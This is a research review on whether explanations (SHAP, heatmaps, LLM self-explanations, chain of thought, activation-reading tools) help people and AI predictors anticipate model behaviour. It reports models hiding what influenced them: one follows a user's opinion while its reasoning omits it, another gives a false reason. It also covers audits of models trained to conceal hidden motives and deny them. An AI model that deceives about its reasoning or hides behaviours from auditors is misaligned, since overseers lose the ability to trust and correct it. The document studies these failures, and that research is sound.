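Experts might be able to recognise when a model has relied on something irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. They first assessed two cases without AI and were right 73% of the time. They then assessed six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays. The table shows how their accuracy changed from the initial 73%, in percentage points.

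| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, but the 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The study found no clear benefit, though a moderate one remains possible.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In one case it describes, the highlights lay outside the lungs, yet some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour interprets this to mean that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to tell them. Some may instead have noticed the odd highlights but trusted the prediction anyway. The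 accuracy figures don't show which happened, because the clinicians didn't have to predict the model's outputs.

Other experiments with doctors also found that explanations added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the gain from heatmaps wasn't significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

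In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation of which features mattered did not increase that influence. How useful the doctors found the explanations did not correlate with whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions.

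Results from fraud detection are similar. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) summarises an experiment in which professional fraud analysts reviewed real past online purchases. The researchers already knew which purchases were fraudulent. LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter did not improve the analysts' decisions over seeing only the model's score.

Chen and Talwalkar also describe an experiment on assigning scientific papers to reviewers, where organisers choose from a list prepared by a model. Participants stood in for the organisers and matched short summaries to articles. Those who saw highlights from standard explanation methods made significantly worse decisions than those who saw only the model's scores, although most believed the highlights helped. In one example, SHAP failed to highlight a passage about rising river levels, the only detail that distinguished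 the right article from the others.

Participants made better decisions when the researchers highlighted passages in the article that resembled the summary than when they saw either the scores alone or the standard explanations. These highlights were not meant to explain the model. People choosing a match needed to know more about the documents, and information about the model helped them less. The result is weaker evidence about auditors, who may need to understand the model itself.

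### Judges, auditors and regulators

Computer science appears to have few studies of how judges, auditors or regulators read AI explanations, though law and accounting journals may contain others. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal justice, found large gaps in knowledge about how judges respond to AI advice. So far, such advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

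State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) ran the closest study, *The explanation dialogues*. They showed legal academics and practitioners several explanations of automated credit decisions, including SHAP scores and similar cases with a different outcome. They collected nine usable questionnaires and interviewed six legal professionals. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. The researchers asked about the experts' expectations and reasoning, so the study doesn't show how well the experts could predict the system's decisions.

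In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 online participants played judges making parole decisions, with explanations that the researchers simulated using random numbers. For *Vichara* (2026), three practising Indian advocates rated 100 explanations of predicted court judgments for clarity and usefulness. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) argues that explanations in the form of claims and exceptions suit courts best because they resemble legal disputes, but it bases this claim on legal analysis.

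*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) sets out what auditors can conclude from the explanations of a system that flags employees as possible security risks. For instance, it advises against treating a feature that influenced one employee's alert as a general sign of an insider threat. It also recommends recording which employees the system used for comparison, since the ranking of features depends on them. Nobody has yet tested whether these recommendations improve audits.

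More specific claims about these readers therefore have to be inferred from other groups. Like the clinicians, judges may know their subject well but not how to read a heatmap or a SHAP chart, and the clinicians' expertise did little to protect them from a biased model. Auditors with technical training may be more like the data scientists Kaur and colleagues studied. Experience helped that group but didn't prevent serious misreadings.

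Judges and auditors may also have far more time than participants in an experiment. In Chromik and colleagues' study, people with a moderator explored the explanations for 9.8 minutes on average, compared with 3.8 minutes for the online workers, and their predictions were somewhat closer to the model's. But the researchers also recruited the two groups differently, and people with a moderator could ask questions, so the extra time may not be the reason.

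### Explanation types by audience

The table combines these results with the properties of each method. Its entries for rules and for judges, auditors and regulators rely most on inference.

| Explanation | Reader | What they need to know first | What it can help them predict | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | Lay person | The average output from which the scores start, and that features can interact | Roughly how high the output will be for a similar case | Taking a score as the effect of changing that feature |
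| SHAP scores | Data scientist | What the score axis measures | The effects of changes, if the model is a weighted sum of independent features | Taking scores for predictions, or a plausible chart as proof of a sound model |
| LIME weights | Lay person | That the weights apply near one case and the ranges are bins | Outputs for very similar cases | Taking the edge of a range as the point where the output changes |
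| Rule | Lay person or professional | Which cases it covers and how often it holds | Outputs for the cases it covers | Applying it to other cases |
| Counterfactual | Person affected by the decision | That everything else must stay the same | The output for the one change it names | Assuming that features it leaves out don't matter |
| Similar cases | Lay person | Whether the outcomes shown are the model's outputs or real results | Outputs for close matches, if the outcomes are the model's | Assuming that the model uses every feature on display |
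| Image heatmap | Data scientist | That it shows where the model looked, not what it recognised there | Outputs that depend on an obvious area, such as a snowy background | Reading too much into the highlights and missing simpler patterns |
| Image heatmap | Clinician | What the highlights mean and which areas are medically relevant | Cases in which the model may be wrong | Accepting the output even though the highlights are in an irrelevant place |
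| Readable model | Data scientist | How its parts combine | The output for any input | Finding a reason for an odd pattern instead of checking the data |
| Any of these | Judge, auditor or regulator | Probably the same, and how someone chose the cases | Largely untested | Probably treating the explanation of one case as a description of the whole system |

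## Whether language models' accounts of themselves predict their answers

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary words, so users don't need a separate explanation method or skill in reading charts. But the model produces these explanations the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons led to the answer. Researchers have therefore tested whether the reason a model gives for one answer helps people predict its answers to related questions.

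### The first tests

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to run this test on free-text explanations. In its simplest example, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who believes the explanation will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. If the model answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the second answer is correct.

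When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and few people there eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but GPT-4 didn't apply the same reasoning to the second question.

Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation a model gave of its own answer. On general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers, people judged which answer the explanation implied. The researchers dropped about two in five follow-up questions because the explanation implied no answer. On the rest, GPT-4's answer matched the implied one 81% to 84% of the time, and GPT-3.5's matched about 77% of the time. Whether the models wrote their reasons before or after answering made little difference. An explanation's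 plausibility to people had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well it predicted the model's answers, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the models easier to predict.

However, the study did not measure how well people could predict the models' answers without explanations. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly, so someone who knew the right answers might have predicted the follow-ups almost as well without seeing the explanations.

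Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, included that comparison in a standard test covering 12 topics, such as hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and power seeking. They avoided questions with an objectively right answer, because an explanation that merely taught calculus could help someone predict a model that is good at calculus. They gave GPT-4 ten similar questions with the model's answers and explanations, then had it estimate how likely the model was to answer yes to a new question. They gave it no explanation for the new question, because that could have revealed the answer.

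On average, none of the four explanation methods improved GPT-4's predictions. With self-explanations, the error score (zero for perfect predictions) was 0.10 for both models tested. Without explanations, it was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. On questions about situational awareness, one model's self-explanations raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27.

To check whether GPT-4 was just bad at using explanations, Mills and colleagues also had it predict the outputs of an artificial model that added up five scores. A vague but accurate explanation cut the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and a list of the model's weights cut it to 0.16. This suggests that the real explanations contained little useful information. But the two language models were small even for 2023, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

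### Normalized simulatability gain in 18 models

Mayne and colleagues got better results from newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. Six of their seven datasets contained ordinary records, which the models used to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about unavoidable road accidents. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions, each made up of an original question and a related one. Five AI predictors saw the original question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to the related question, both with and without seeing its explanation.

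The main measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the predictors were wrong about 30 times in 100 without explanations. Explanations removed about 11 of those errors, a reduction of 36.5%: (0.8119 − 0.7037) / (1 − 0.7037) = 0.365.

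| Model explained | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 points | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 points | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 points | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 points | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 points | 30.8% |

The first two rows show the lowest and highest normalized gains among the 18 models. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but the commercial models showed no such trend, and letting models reason for longer made little difference.

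The subject mattered more, with the normalized gain averaging 43% on diabetes records but only 6% on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all the Gemma models made predictions worse, with a score of −30% for the 12-billion-parameter version.

Some errors were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalized gain of 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for only some of the errors.

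### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues report how often all five predictors were wrong after reading an explanation. The rates ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. These rates may include cases in which all five would have been wrong without the explanation.

In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. This explanation implied that the car would stay on course whoever was in its path. But when the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

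Mayne and colleagues found little sign that the concealed bias this example seems to show is part of a general pattern. When the models judged people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing race, sex or age did not. On cancer records, the rate of misleading explanations was 83% higher when the patient's radiation therapy changed. Models may mostly have trouble describing how they use the details that matter to the task. The gains were also low in a small additional test on social stereotypes, at 9% for one model and 3% for another, so self-explanations on social and ethical subjects deserve particular caution.

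A model's stated confidence in an answer gives users some indication of how useful its explanation is. Explanations improved predictions by 12 points when stated confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low. This pattern was consistent for the commercial models but mixed for smaller open ones. Stated confidence was rarely low.

### Explanations from other models

An explanation might improve predictions of a model's answers just by pointing out what usually matters in such cases, even if it contains no information specific to that model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

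| Models explained | Normalized gain, own explanations | Normalized gain, other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were consistently better than the replacements, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, but the replacements still produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another capable model could supply once it knew the answer.

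In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The researchers then gave the employee more education and a longer time at the company. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' new answers when they read each model's own explanation, and were wrong when the explanations were swapped.

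For models that reason before answering, some of this advantage may come from their written reasoning, which isn't available to other models. The Gemma 3 models don't produce such reasoning but still had an advantage of 1.7 points, which suggests a small amount of self-knowledge. The source of the advantage doesn't matter to a user who only wants a better prediction. It matters more to an investigator who suspects that a model has an unusual flaw, because another model's explanation is unlikely to include that flaw.

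### Chain of thought, quoted sentences and single words

Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth, of the University of Vienna, compared several kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. The models could decline to answer some questions because the passage did not contain the answer. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

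| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Model's reason, given after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The sentences and words came from a feature attribution method. A single word barely helped the predictor, probably because it lacked context. For the fluent version, another language model turned the attribution results into one concise sentence. This helped far less than quoting the passage directly, though readers may prefer fluent explanations.

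Chain of thought may have helped so much because it often contains information that bears on the second question. In one case, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. But the model's reasoning about the first question included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Given this reasoning, which contained information about the passage as well as about the model, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

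Hong and Roth tested how much of a chain of thought's predictive value comes from information about the task and how much from information about the model's own habits. They had GPT-5 mini predict one model's answers from another model's chain of thought. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Mistral's and Qwen's answers by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 points for Llama's own answers. Reasoning that revealed only Llama's habits would not have helped predict the other two models, so roughly three quarters of the gain seems to come from information about the task. The split is approximate because some models may be easier to predict than others.

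Chain of thought did not have this advantage in other studies. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between reasons written before the answer and reasons written after it. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models gave to users were more helpful than their chains of thought. The explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722. The models had also been asked to explain themselves, not just to solve the problem. A long chain of thought may be most useful when it repeats facts that the predictor needs for the next question.

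### Stronger predictors and human readers

Better predictors gained less from explanations. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's prediction accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini had less room to improve, but that only partly explains its smaller gain, because it also achieved a smaller share of its possible improvement (about 23%, compared with 34% for Qwen).

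Explanations helped partly by correcting the predictors' bias toward expecting changes. When a model had kept the same answer, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% of the time with them. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 17% to 12%. Simply telling the predictors to expect fewer changes might have achieved some of the same improvement.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, presented to them as a "robot", would answer yes-or-no questions. In the first phase, the volunteers saw its answer to a related question, and in the second they also saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

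The volunteers' written comments suggest why explanations had mixed effects. Volunteers predicted well when an explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question. An explanation helped less when the new question changed a condition it did not mention. Persuasive details sometimes misled volunteers. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one volunteer changed a correct prediction to a wrong one on a question about police officers.

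In the same study, explanations raised a weaker AI predictor's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. Unlike the volunteers, the AI predictors could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. The AI predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, even though there were just two possible answers.

Chen and colleagues had found better agreement. On their general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. But the researchers had asked what an explanation logically implied, which leaves less room for different guesses about the model.

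Mills and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with ten people, each of whom spent 40 hours making predictions. Explanations did not clearly help either GPT-4 or the people overall. Self-explanations did help people predict hiring decisions, but GPT-4 did equally well there without them. GPT-4 was more accurate than people on almost every topic.

### Training models to give predictive reasons

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that makes their answers easier to predict. Each round of training has four steps:

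1. The model answers a question and a changed version of it, with a chain of thought.
2. A second language model reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer to the changed version.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model can rewrite its reasoning up to ten times until the second model predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce reasoning that led to correct predictions and less likely to produce reasoning that misled the predictor.

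In one set of tests, the researchers added a hint to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and left it out of the changed version. The predictor had to work out whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The training was meant only to make models admit to following hints, not to stop them from doing so.

In one case, a user described eating the last donut, which their husband had been saving, and suggested that this wasn't wrong. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed both before and after training. Before training, its reasoning treated the matter as minor and omitted the fact that the user's opinion had decided the answer. After training, its reasoning included a prediction that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and a plan to adjust the answer to fit the user's view. A reader of this reasoning could predict that the model would give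 the opposite answer if the user expressed no opinion.

Hase and Potts scored the hint tests on how often the predictor detected that a hint had changed an answer and how often it correctly classified an answer as unchanged by a hint. The score is the square root of the product of these two rates, so a predictor that never detects a hint's influence gets zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On one dataset, the share of hint-driven answers that the predictor detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

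On ordinary questions, where the changed version might ask for the "least" instead of the "most" of something, training improved accuracy by only about 2 points. The gap is large, even though the two scales differ. On two of the four datasets, predictions made from the answers alone also improved, which means the gain came from more consistent answers rather than from the reasoning. On the other two, the benefit of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. A separate test on general-knowledge exam questions showed no improvement.

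The hint tests may be easier because the model only has to report whether a single, conspicuous hint influenced its answer. On an ordinary question, many features of the input could affect the answer, and the model has no information about which of them the next question will change.

Training on one kind of test did not improve results on the other. The improvement also depended on the type of hint. A large Qwen model's score rose from 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Models trained this way may therefore still fail to mention influences that their training did not cover.

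### When the predictor ignores the explanation

Antonin Poché and colleagues identified two ways tests with AI predictors can go wrong. In their September 2026 study, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, language models of up to 15 billion parameters predicted the outputs of small models that sort texts into categories, such as film reviews by sentiment or biographies by occupation.

The first problem is that AI predictors, like people, can solve the task themselves instead of using the explanation. The classifier was wrong in half of the cases, as in Hase and Bansal's forward test, so this strategy should score only 50%. Yet on several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when they saw only the text and the category names. To score 70%, a predictor must match at least 20 of the classifier's 50 mistakes in every 100 cases. It can do this without any information about the classifier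 if both models misread the same texts.

Explanations then had little room to improve the predictions. Three of the four predictors improved slightly with them, but the fourth did not follow this pattern. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another linked it to "scholarship" and "professor". Predictors scored 71.2% with either method. Explicitly telling the predictor to imitate the classifier generally lowered the predictor's score.

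Researchers can block this shortcut by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 0", but then an explanation can score well just by revealing what the labels mean, which is the second problem. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with an explanation that only named the predicted category, for instance by linking "Class 0" to "surgeon". It contained nothing about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real explanation method in the test.

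Poché and colleagues leave open the possibility that predictors sometimes use explanations. Their predictors did not reason before answering, and larger models might behave differently. Explanations helped more on a difficult task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. The researchers recommend testing on unfamiliar tasks and on more cases in which the model makes mistakes, using several predictors, and including a comparison with an explanation that only leaks the labels.

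### How these problems affect the earlier results

The first shortcut affects the results of Chen and colleagues most, because they did not measure accuracy without explanations. One of their tests partly guards against it. When they made each model defend the answer it had not chosen, the share of correct predictions fell from 83% to 38%, so the predictions depended on what the model had been made to say. But the defended answer changed along with the explanation, and either could have misled the predictor.

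When researchers compare accuracy with and without explanations, a predictor that solves the task itself gets the same benefit in both conditions. This shortcut is therefore more likely to hide a real gain than to create a false one, so it is a bigger concern for the negative result of Mills and colleagues. Their questions had no objectively right answers, which makes the shortcut harder, and their artificial model showed that GPT-4 could use a good explanation. However, GPT-4 had no prior knowledge of how that artificial model would answer. It may have relied less on explanations when it could already predict how another language model would respond.

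Another objection to the positive results is that explanations may help the predictor solve the task without telling it much about the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by exchanging explanations. Their results support a small gain from self-knowledge, but most of the total gain could still come from help with the task. Hong and Roth's transfer test addresses the same objection for chain of thought. Their earlier study reported no such test, so its gains of 15 and 30 points for AI predictors may come largely from useful facts in the explanations.

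Hase and Potts controlled best for predictions that could succeed without the reasoning. They compared predictions made from the reasoning with predictions made from the answer alone. For the ordinary questions, they also kept only cases in which the model and the predictor disagreed about the right answer, so a predictor that relied on its own answer would be wrong. With these controls, reading the reasoning improved predictions by at most about 3 points.

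None of these studies hid the meaning of the answers, so the label-leaking problem does not apply to them.

### Human users and agents

AI predictors can show that an explanation contains useful information, but not that a person will find and use it. The volunteers' gain of 2 points is the most direct evidence about users, and it comes from one small study of GPT-4, a model from 2023. None of these studies tested people on explanations from the 18 newer models. People might gain more from an explanation than a strong AI predictor does, because they know less about how language models usually answer. They might also gain less, because they misread the explanation or trust it too much.

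Agents' tasks differ even more from what these studies tested, since every test ended in a single short answer, usually yes or no. Chen and colleagues point out that longer outputs are harder to score. For example, many different summaries would fit a model's explanation that it includes people's names in its summaries. Similarly, an agent's statement that it will book the cheapest flight might help a user predict which ticket it will buy, but not which websites it will visit or what it will do if the payment fails.

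Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations became less useful as the new case differed from the original in more ways. This is a particular problem for agents, whose situation changes with every action.

The models in these tests also had little reason to misrepresent how they judged a medical record or an employee's file. An agent that had broken a rule to finish its task might have such a reason. The hint tests come closest to this situation because they check whether a model discloses something that influenced it. But Hase and Potts describe their hints as somewhat artificial, and they did not test whether the training would make an agent disclose that it had broken a rule.

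## Whether reading a model's internals helps predict its behaviour

A language model's account of its own answer can leave out something that influenced the answer. Some researchers therefore study the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes each piece of text. If a tool can turn these numbers into an explanation of an output, that explanation should help people predict what the model will do when the input changes.

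### Three tools for reading activations

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a short list of features, each with a label such as "AI regulation". During training, it learns a large dictionary of features and has to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. This training doesn't make the features readable, so a person or a language model labels each one afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is most active. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label can pass the usual tests even if it describes something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature does.

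An activation oracle takes a model's activations and a question, such as "What is the assistant's goal?", and answers in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do this on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples asked about instructions the original model had received, and others asked for the text just before or after the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists several faults of current oracles, including vague and invented answers. An oracle may also do well just by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that.

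A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in four or five short pieces of text, without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model together. One writes a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward for the description.

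That reward doesn't require the description to be true. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that a tool whose training started from implausible statements rebuilt activations nearly as well as usual, although 99.3% of the statements it produced after training were implausible.

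Even with normal training, the descriptions contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, however, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on themes that recur across neighbouring pieces of text rather than on single claims.

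### How CHIVE finds and tests causes

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested all three tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their automated system, CHIVE, works mostly with real conversations between people and chatbots. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time.
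3. Opus suggests causes and tests them by editing the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 experiments. The model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and another language model counts how many responses still show the behaviour.
4. A language model judges how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than "max" and then adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, the result lies between 2 and 11, but Gemma usually described the range as if "max" were its upper limit, giving 2 to 9. CHIVE tried several edits:

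| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two values do | 73% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |

Gemma made the error because the names suggest the limits of a range. A programmer who knew this could predict that using neutral names would nearly eliminate the error and that adding a comment would reduce it much less.

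Karvonen and colleagues used only the measured effects of the edits as the ground truth, because many of CHIVE's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. The researchers left out cases in between, and those with vague causes, effects that didn't recur, or edits that changed several things at once.

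### No improvement on the transcript alone

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true. It did this once with only the transcript and once with each tool, which it could use up to five times per claim. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

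| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. Changing how often Opus could use a tool, or how much of the text it could examine each time, moved its score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The tools also did not help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned before answering, or with the full set of 4,433 claims about Gemma before filtering. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success. They seem unlikely to have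 been biased against the tools, because all four had worked on activation oracles and three on natural-language autoencoders.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's text explicitly described the edited feature as the cause in only three cases (0.6%). Checking every piece of text in the transcripts, not just the pieces the predictor had selected, raised this to only 1.2%. Looser hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already work out from the transcript.

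The tools affected some of the predictor's answers. In one conversation, Gemma looked up the goals of a Twitch streamer called "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In another case, the descriptions showed that Gemma was repeating a memorised association, which corrected the predictor's answer.

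The natural-language autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. A reader who finds no cause in the autoencoder's description may take that as evidence that there isn't one.

### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. After training on tens of thousands of claims, both predicted about as well on new conversations as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. They also improved on conversations from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in difficult scenarios.

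The training carried over to hints planted in prompts, although it hadn't included any. Hase and Potts had trained models on hints and found little improvement on ordinary questions. The carry-over to hints was uneven, however. In one test, users described a personal conflict and gave their own opinion about who was in the wrong. The smaller model identified 82% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its answer, with 9% false alarms. The larger model identified only 11%, with no false alarms.

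These predictions don't seem to depend on special access to the model's own workings. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size on identical data about one of the two, and both predicted that model's behaviour equally well. Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage for models' own explanations, but on different tasks.

Written self-explanations were less successful. Without training, they didn't help any of five AI predictors. After the Qwen models learned to explain their behaviour in the style of CHIVE's reports, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The models had learned to describe specific edits and their effects confidently, but these descriptions were often wrong. Strong predictors could already do well from the transcript, so relying on the explanations was more likely to make their predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues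 suggest that Mayne and colleagues got better results because their models classified structured records, whereas CHIVE selects unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations.

A chain of thought can also give the wrong reason. When Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. When CHIVE moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

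### Why the tools helped in audits

The same kinds of tools have done better at auditing models that researchers trained to hide something. In a word game where a model gives hints about a secret word but never reveals it, the activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an audit of a model with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. AI auditors with a natural-language autoencoder found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Those without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading internals. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

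A broader test gave more mixed results. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. One model was sceptical of AI regulation. An AI investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two tools that only tried many varied prompts. Across all the models, the best prompting tool raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some models but slightly reduced success on those trained most strongly against confessing.

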